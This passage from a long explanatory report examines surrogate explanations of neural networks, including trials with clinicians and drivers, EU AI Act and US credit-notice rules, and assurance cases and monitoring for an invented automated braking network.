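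According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, six with it and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models, one of which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73%.

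| AI model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps added 1.5 points when the model was accurate and recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost when it was biased, even though the researchers had made the bias easy to spot. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a heatmap that highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Clinicians have to know both what a heatmap represents and what it implies about the prediction, and many apparently did not make that connection.

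The study was a web survey, so clinicians might behave differently with real patients. It also cannot show how they would respond to a rule such as "aged 80 or over, so pneumonia". The bias is explicit in such a rule, which might make it easier to notice, but this would need to be tested in a trial.

### Newer trials with clinicians

More recent studies mostly find that a model's predictions help people much more than its explanations do. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw similar images from the training data as an explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant, but with ten participants the study could have missed a modest effect. Explanations made the clinicians more confident, but some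 became less accurate. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. It was 88.5% when they also had heatmaps, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

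Some studies have also found that explanations help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations, a significant improvement. But while 34 of them did better with explanations, 20 did worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that people found very reassuring.

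### Trials of trees, rules and LIME

Very few trials have given clinicians, drivers, pilots or air traffic controllers a surrogate of a neural network and then measured their decisions. The closest studies used laypeople, other kinds of model or explanations written by hand.

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction a digital assistant recommended a turn, which was wrong about 30% of the time. It justified its advice with a sentence, a decision tree or a highlighted image. People made fewer mistakes with sentences than with trees or images. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves and trained participants to spot giveaways in the bad ones, such as a mention of the weather. A giveaway is probably easier to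 find in a sentence than in a tree, which may account for part of the difference. No group went without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether any of them helped.

In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's decisions more accurately from decision trees than from text, although those with little computing experience did better with text. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) also found that a tree helped people predict a self-driving car's behavior better than text did. Participants rated the text as easier to use, so a developer who chose a format by those ratings would have picked the one that helped less with prediction.

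At least one study has tested LIME under time pressure. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which people do little better than chance. The AI advice they received was wrong in half the cases. One group saw no explanation, one saw the words LIME had highlighted, and one saw a justification written by ChatGPT. The model LIME explained was a simpler text classifier, not a neural network.

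Without extra pressure, people who saw LIME's highlights were less likely to adopt correct advice than people who saw no explanation. Haduong and Smith suspect that the highlights reduced trust because they made little sense. For example, LIME marked the word "is" as a sign of a genuine review. When participants had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus, the LIME group became worse at adopting correct advice and at rejecting wrong advice. People rushed, taking about 20 seconds on average, and some simply accepted the AI's answer.

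The ChatGPT group had the highest accuracy, even though the explanations it received had no connection with the classifier and ChatGPT would have justified either answer. An explanation can therefore be helpful without being faithful, and a trial that only compares a surrogate with no explanation doesn't establish whether the surrogate's content made the difference.

In medicine, the review of imaging studies describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts saw highlights from LIME, highlights from another method, or counterfactual images. The counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews in which cardiovascular clinicians discussed several explanation formats, including if-then rules from a method called Anchors. Many wanted a quick summary first and more detail on request. The interviews collected opinions, so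 they don't show whether explanations would improve the clinicians' decisions.

### Investigators and engineers

A common objection to these results is that they come from the wrong users, since an operator has seconds to check an explanation while an engineer or accident investigator has days. EASA, the European aviation regulator, also treats these groups separately, as Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque describe in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2025).

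Operators may have too little time to study an explanation in an emergency. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for pilots, found that pilots facing an urgent diversion tended to check only the nearest airport, which they could do quickly without AI. They compared options in detail when they had more time. Drivers have even less time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) cites 1,143 cases in which drivers took over from an automated system. Average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer, which is too short to study a decision tree.

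For engineers, the evidence consists mainly of faults they have found using explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading apartments by reading the formula and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms. Surrogates had earlier revealed the credit network's wrong response to account age, and the gearbox table exposed a fault in the surrogate itself. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched AI agents direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. A display showed which aircraft one agent treated as relevant, and the controllers worked out from it that the agent was too cautious about a plane catching up with another at only 12 knots.

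This makes the reply plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The successes have no comparison group of engineers who looked for the same faults without explanations, and reports rarely mention faults that an explanation hid. Extra time is not enough to prevent mistakes. Lakkaraju and Bastani misled experts even though those experts were judging a model as a whole, which is closer to an auditor's job than to an operator's. An investigator's real advantage is being able to change an input and rerun the network, which is impossible if the owner refuses access.

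### A trial for the braking network

Suppose a developer wants to show drivers the rules from the six-leaf tree fitted to the invented braking network. The trial should take place in a driving simulator, with ordinary drivers assigned at random to one of four arms:

1. The display shows only whether the network is braking.
2. It also shows the tree's rule.
3. It shows a rule of the same length from a tree fitted to a different network. If this works as well as the real rule, the real rule's content is not what helps.
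4. It shows no rule but warns when the road is slippery, since a simple warning might help more than an explanation.

The drivers need to see cases where the network is wrong and cases where the surrogate is wrong. We can assume the network's two-second rule is right on dry roads.

| Type of case | State | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 35 m, 20 m/s, dry | brakes | brakes |
| Network wrong | 45 m, 20 m/s, slippery | doesn't brake | doesn't brake |
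| Outputs differ | 25 m, 14 m/s, dry | brakes | doesn't brake |
| Outputs match but the rule misleads | 20 m, 14 m/s, dry | brakes | brakes |

In the "outputs differ" case, the display withholds the rule, so the trial tests whether the missing explanation makes drivers cancel correct braking. The last case uses the tree's false counterfactual from earlier, according to which the network would release the brake at 22.5 metres, when it would actually do so at 28. Researchers can pause the simulator after such cases and ask drivers what the network would do at 25 metres.

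The test has to run at real speed. On the slippery road, a driver closing at 20 metres per second must brake by 50 metres. If the message appears at 80 metres, the driver has 1.5 seconds. A driver who needs 3.1 seconds to take over must see it by 112 metres, and that leaves no time to read it. If showing the message that early is impractical, the developer could teach drivers the rules beforehand and test whether they remember them. Takeover times in simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars, so the researchers should check the timing on a test track.

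As with fidelity, the researchers should report each type of case separately. Suppose an explanation improves decisions by 1 percentage point when the network is right and worsens them by 10 points when it is wrong. If the network is wrong in half the trial's cases, the average effect is −4.5 points, but if it is wrong in 1% of them, the average is +0.89 points. The researchers should also let drivers experience long stretches of correct braking before an error, because people who expect frequent errors stay unusually alert.

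The number of drivers depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of network errors that drivers catch without and with the rule, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% standard. For a rise from 60% to 70%, that is 353. Decisions by the same driver are not independent. If each driver faces ten such cases, and the correlation between one driver's decisions is 0.1, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 670 decisions, or 68 drivers per arm.

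The developer should publish the pass mark before the first driver takes part. A reasonable one would have four conditions:

- Drivers who see the real rule catch more network errors than drivers in the first and third arms, with both 95% confidence intervals entirely above zero.
- When the surrogate is wrong, the share of bad decisions is at most 2 points higher than without explanations, even at the upper end of the interval. A margin this narrow needs its own sample-size calculation and probably more drivers.
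- Drivers do not cancel correct braking more often, by the same margin.
- They start braking no more than 0.1 seconds later on average, which is 2 metres at this speed.

If the rule fails, the developer should not show it to drivers, even if drivers like it. Investigators could still use the tree, but testing it with them requires a separate trial in which they study recorded crashes and have more time and access to the network. That trial would measure how many investigators discover that the network ignores the road surface, and how long they take, with and without the tree.

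## Assembling the evidence that regulators and safety assessors need

A developer who has tested a surrogate thoroughly must still convince outsiders such as a regulator, a court or an independent assessor who must approve the system before release. What they can demand depends on the law. Several European and American rules call for explanations of AI outputs but barely address explanations that only approximate the model.

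### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These fall into two groups, according to a guide by the law firm COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), with Annex III listing sensitive uses, such as assessing creditworthiness, and Annex I listing product laws, such as those for medical devices. Three articles bear on explanations, and the European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86* pages give their current wording.

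Article 13 requires the companies that develop high-risk systems, called providers, to make those systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the outputs. The instructions must describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a provider without an explanation tool does not clearly break this rule. The instructions must also be correct and complete, which a provider would have trouble achieving if it included a surrogate's rules without giving their fidelity or the cases in which they fail.

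Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of what could help them. A surrogate could be such a tool, but the article does not require one.

Article 86 comes closest to requiring an explanation of a single decision. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from a European consumer group, argues that it must also enable people to challenge the decision. A surrogate's rule would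 help them do so only if it reflected how the network actually produced its output.

None of the three articles mentions approximations of a model. A surrogate that matches the network in 60% of dangerous cases and one that matches it in 99.9% are both "interpretation tools", and the assessor has to decide whether either is good enough.

### When the articles apply

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed many of these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The table gives the dates that follow from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

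| Articles | Systems | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 | Annex III uses, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 and 14 | Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| 13 and 14 | Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft | Not directly applicable |
| 86 | Most Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 |

Articles 13 and 14 therefore do not yet bind anyone in December 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026.

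The right in Article 86 may still have little practical effect. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. The amended transition rules also exempt most high-risk systems that enter the market before that part applies, unless their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a bank already using a neural network for credit decisions owes applicants no explanation under Article 86 until it significantly redesigns the network. A court might read the law differently, and other EU laws may help the applicant. EU data protection law, for example, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions.

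The invented braking network belongs in the third row of the table. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that only a few provisions apply directly to Section B products, and Articles 13, 14 and 86 do not. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B. The Act affects these products mainly through the rules specific to each industry. In aviation, for instance, the Omnibus requires the authorities to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write rules on AI safety components.

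Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that the right to an explanation under Article 86 excludes safety components in road traffic, utilities and critical digital infrastructure. A driver could not use it to demand an explanation of a traffic-control system's decision.

### Medicine and aviation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices for safety and effectiveness. US law has no general rule requiring an explanation of each output, but the FDA's non-binding guidance encourages makers to tell users how a model works, how well it performs and where it is likely to fail.

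Explanations have more legal weight for software that advises health professionals. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some of this software from regulation as a device if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

Suppose a hospital program uses a network to recommend an antibiotic and shows the doctor a rule from a surrogate tree. The network produced the recommendation, so the doctor is reviewing an approximation of its basis. The statute does not say whether reviewing an approximation is enough. A maker relying on the exemption would at least need to show that the rule matches the network for patients like the one being treated, and that changing the facts in the rule changes the network's recommendation.

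The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written more about explanations, though mostly as guidance. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA separates the explanations that pilots and controllers need during operation from those that engineers, certifiers and investigators need before or after it. It asks for information that is understandable, reliable, relevant and timely. The paper sets no minimum fidelity for a surrogate, so an applicant who wants to use one has to propose and defend a standard for "reliable". In November 2025 EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

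### Refused credit in the United States

The clearest legal duty to explain an individual decision applies to American lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender's statement of reasons to give the specific reasons for a refusal (U.S. Code, 2021). Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for the rule, officially interprets it in *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice must mention it, even if the applicant cannot see why it matters. But the notice can be very short. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without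 adding that the period was too short or how much longer it should have been.

*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) applied these rules to complex models. It concluded that lenders may not use a model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand the model is no defence. Its first endnote covers surrogates and similar methods of fitting explanations after the fact. It states that these explanations approximate models and that "creditors must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", but adds that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

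The Bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its Federal Register notice (2025) gives three general reasons for the withdrawals: the Bureau wanted to reduce compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and it saw no need to protect lenders who had relied on the guidance. The notice does not say that the circular's reasoning about explanations was wrong, and it describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

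The withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official interpretation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect in July 2026, including the end of the "effects test" for policies that unintentionally harm a protected group, but none concerns the notice of reasons. A lender can no longer be accused of ignoring the circular, but a lender that sends inaccurate reasons still breaks the rule. The CFPB is less likely to enforce the rule for now, although it said in its notice that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers.

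### Checking the reasons in a credit notice

The official interpretation accepts two ways of choosing the reasons for a refusal from a scoring system, along with any other method that gives substantially similar results. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who just passed or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 120 points and the refused applicant has 70.

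| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Payment history | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| Age of accounts | 10 | 30 | 35 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 25 points on debt when compared with people who just passed, but 25 points on the age of accounts when compared with all applicants. The rule therefore allows a choice of baseline that can change the leading reason, just as the baseline changed the attributions of speed and gap in the braking example.

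A neural network does not give points for each factor, so the lender might take them from an additive surrogate. Those points describe the surrogate, but the rule concerns the factors that the lender's actual system used. The lender can test the reasons by rerunning the network. Suppose the network approves scores above 0.5 and gave this applicant 0.30. Changing only the applicant's debt to the average for people who just passed raises the score to 0.34, while doing the same for only the age of accounts raises it to 0.52. A notice based on a surrogate that identified only debt would leave out the factor that mattered most.

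Changing one factor at a time can also miss a reason. If a network refuses anyone who has either high debt or very new accounts, an applicant with both would still be refused after correcting either one, so neither factor would seem to matter. The lender should therefore test pairs of factors as well. The text of Regulation B doesn't require these tests or prescribe any method, but a lender that has never checked a surrogate's reasons against the network has little basis for calling them accurate.

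### What an assurance case contains

Lenders know what kind of statement they have to produce, but developers of most other systems have to propose a standard as well as meet it. A common way to do so is an assurance case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into narrower claims that should make the main one true if they all hold. Each narrower claim needs evidence and a pass mark. The case also lists its assumptions, so that an assessor can look for circumstances in which the evidence is correct but the claim is false.

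A developer can use the same structure to argue that an explanation is reliable enough. Suppose the developer of the invented braking network wants accident investigators to use a surrogate that brakes when closing speed divided by gap is above a fitted threshold. The main claim could be:

*When the car is closing on a vehicle ahead at 2 to 40 metres per second, with a gap of 2 to 120 metres, a trained investigator can use the surrogate to predict whether this version of the network would have braked at a different gap or speed.*

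This wording excludes several uses of the surrogate. It is not meant for drivers, and using it with them would require a separate trial. It does not describe the network's internal steps, and it cannot establish whether braking was the right decision or what caused a crash. The phrase "different gap or speed" means changing one input while holding the other fixed, so the claim covers only direct effects.

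The table sets out the rest of the case. The pass marks are illustrative, and none of the laws above prescribes them.

| Claim | Evidence | Pass mark | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is used only within its limits | Cases with values outside the limits, missing values and simulated sensor faults | The input check rejects all 299 | No explanations until the check works |
| It matches the network in dangerous states | New, independent encounters with time gaps under 2 seconds, and others from 2 to 2.5 seconds | No disagreement in 368 of each | The surrogate can't explain that region and needs refitting |
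| Its reasons predict the effects of changes | Both models rerun with a changed gap, then with a changed speed | No wrong prediction in 368 cases of each | Withdraw the causal claim for that input |
| Its reasons are stable | 100 refits with new samples and seeds | Same features every time, and a time-gap threshold that varies by at most 0.05 seconds | Report the rival reasons or show none |
| It helps investigators | A randomised trial with recorded crashes | More network faults found, with the 95% interval above zero, and at most 2 points more wrong conclusions | Engineers may use it, but investigators may not |
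| It belongs to the network in the car | Digital fingerprints of the network, the surrogate and the software that prepares their inputs | Every fingerprint matches, and 299 replayed decisions match the log | The explanation is void for that car |
| It is still valid after an update | The earlier tests repeated on new cases | The same pass marks | The surrogate stays switched off |

The 368 comes from the earlier calculation for tests without a failure. That many such tests are enough to support a claim that the disagreement rate is under 1%, when the permitted 5% chance of error is split equally between the two claims in that row.

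### Why the pass marks need care

The second row includes states in which the network does not brake, because a surrogate can match every braking decision and still have the wrong threshold. Suppose the fitted threshold is 0.48 instead of 0.5. The surrogate brakes at time gaps below 2.08 seconds, while the network brakes below 2. Both always brake in states under 2 seconds, so that half of the test does not reveal the error. If the other 368 states are spread evenly between 2 and 2.5 seconds, the surrogate disagrees with the network in about 61 of them.

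This error could mislead an investigator. If the car was closing at 20 metres per second with a gap of 41 metres, the surrogate would indicate that the network should have braked. The investigator might then look for a faulty brake or sensor, even though the network had not reached its threshold.

The developer can repair this surrogate with few queries to the network. If the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a query at the midpoint shows which half contains it. Fifteen queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow that range to less than 0.00001. The developer should repeat the search at several closing speeds, in case the threshold varies, and then test the repaired surrogate on new encounters.

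The main claim can still be false even if every row passes. If each of the seven claims is judged 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all seven are true is about 70%. The assessor should therefore ask which claims have the weakest evidence and which would cause the most harm if they were false. For example, there might be enough test encounters, but all from motorways, when investigators also need explanations of crashes in cities.

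### Version control and refitting

Checking that the outputs agree won't reliably reveal that a surrogate is out of date. Suppose an update makes the braking network brake at time gaps below 2.5 seconds instead of 2. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres, the old surrogate still agrees with the network, because both brake. But the updated network would also have braked at 45 metres, while the surrogate's explanation implies that it would not.

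The log for each decision should therefore identify the exact versions of the network, surrogate and input software the car was using. A developer can identify each file by its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file changes. The developer should also keep the fitting data, random seeds and test results for each version, so that an assessor can rebuild the surrogate years later.

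The surrogate should be switched off after any change to the network's weights, its decision threshold or the way the car prepares its inputs, and stay off until it passes again. A new radar can change the network's behaviour even if the network file is identical. The developer may not have to repeat the trial with investigators after a small update that leaves the surrogate's rule and display unchanged, but should repeat it if the rule gains a new feature or becomes longer.

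Under the Digital Omnibus's transition rules, an update can also bring an older high-risk system within the Act if it significantly changes the system's design after the relevant start date. Article 13 will require the instructions to list any changes the provider had planned at the time of the first assessment. A developer who expects regular updates could plan the refitting and tests along with the updates.

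### Monitoring in use

The tests before release cover a sample of cases, while monitoring can cover every case in which the system runs. For the braking network, the car could follow this procedure:

1. **Let the network act first.** The explanation must not delay braking.
2. **Check the versions and the inputs.** If a fingerprint doesn't match or a value is outside the limits, withhold the explanation.
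3. **Run the surrogate on the same inputs and compare the decisions.** If they differ, withhold the explanation.
4. **Test the reason.** If the surrogate implies that the network would have released the brake at 40 metres, query the network just below and just above that gap. If it does not switch from braking to not braking, withhold the explanation.
5. **Log the result.** Record the inputs, both outputs, the reason, the versions, and whether the explanation was withheld and why.
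6. **Use the fallback.** Give the investigator the recorded inputs and access to the same version of the network, so that they can change the inputs and rerun it.

The fourth step catches errors that comparing decisions misses. For example, it would expose the six-leaf tree's false counterfactual, which arose in a state where the tree and the network made the same decision.

If the surrogate and the network disagree in the third step, the surrogate may be wrong, because it only approximates the network. The network should therefore stay in control unless the developer has separately shown that overriding it would be safer. The car also needs a fallback for braking itself, such as a simple rule-based system that takes over if the network fails. That fallback belongs in the car's safety case and should not depend on the surrogate.

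The developer should report how often the car withholds explanations in each kind of situation. In the earlier driving log, explanations would be available for 98.2% of states but missing for 80 of the 200 braking decisions.

The log can also trigger a review. Suppose the developer claims in the assurance case that the disagreement rate in near-collisions is below 1%, and a fleet of cars records 2,000 independent near-collisions in a year. At a true rate of 1%, we would expect 20 disagreements, and the chance of 30 or more is about 2%. The developer could agree in advance to switch off explanations for near-collisions throughout the fleet if the count reaches 30. A lower trigger would detect problems sooner but cause more false alarms. Any disagreement in a serious crash deserves investigation, whatever the total.

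Withholding works differently in lending, because American law entitles a refused applicant to reasons and the lender normally has 30 days from a complete application to give notice of its decision. When the surrogate and the network disagree, the lender could find the reasons by changing the inputs and rerunning the network, or it could ask a member of staff to decide the application afresh. Under the official interpretation, if the network did not settle the application and a person then refused it, the notice must give reasons from both stages. If the person alone made the decision, the reasons must be the factors that person reviewed, but a lender cannot use a person to supply convenient reasons for a decision that the network made.

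### Why a faithful explanation does not make the system safe

The evidence in the assurance case above concerns only the explanation, so the car could meet the requirements in every row and still be dangerous. On the slippery road described earlier, the network brakes too late and the car hits the vehicle ahead. A perfect surrogate would reproduce that mistake with 100% fidelity, and its reasons would pass every intervention test.

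Conversely, a network might brake safely in every condition even though the explanations drawn from its surrogate are false. Those explanations would mislead an investigator, but they would not make the car's braking worse.

The safety case for the car therefore needs its own evidence, including braking tests on dry, wet and icy roads, the rate of needless braking, the effects of sensor faults, and the performance of the backup system. Any formal proof must cover the model that controls the brakes.

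A surrogate can still contribute to the safety case by revealing hazards. If its rule contains only gap and closing speed, an engineer may ask what happens on ice, test the network on a track and find the fault. Track tests, not the surrogate, then provide the evidence that the car is unsafe and, later, that a repair has worked. The engineer should not argue that the car is safe because the surrogate revealed no dangerous rule, since small surrogates can leave out influences that matter in rare cases.

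An explanation becomes part of the safety case when someone acts on it while the system is running, as did the driver whom the display reassured on the slippery road. The amended AI Act draws a similar distinction when it defines a safety component. Software meant only to assist the user does not have a safety function on that ground alone, but Orrick notes that a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A developer who wants to show the surrogate's explanations to drivers on the road, rather than only to investigators, would therefore have to list misleading explanations among the car's hazards and show that drivers are at least as safe with the display as without it.
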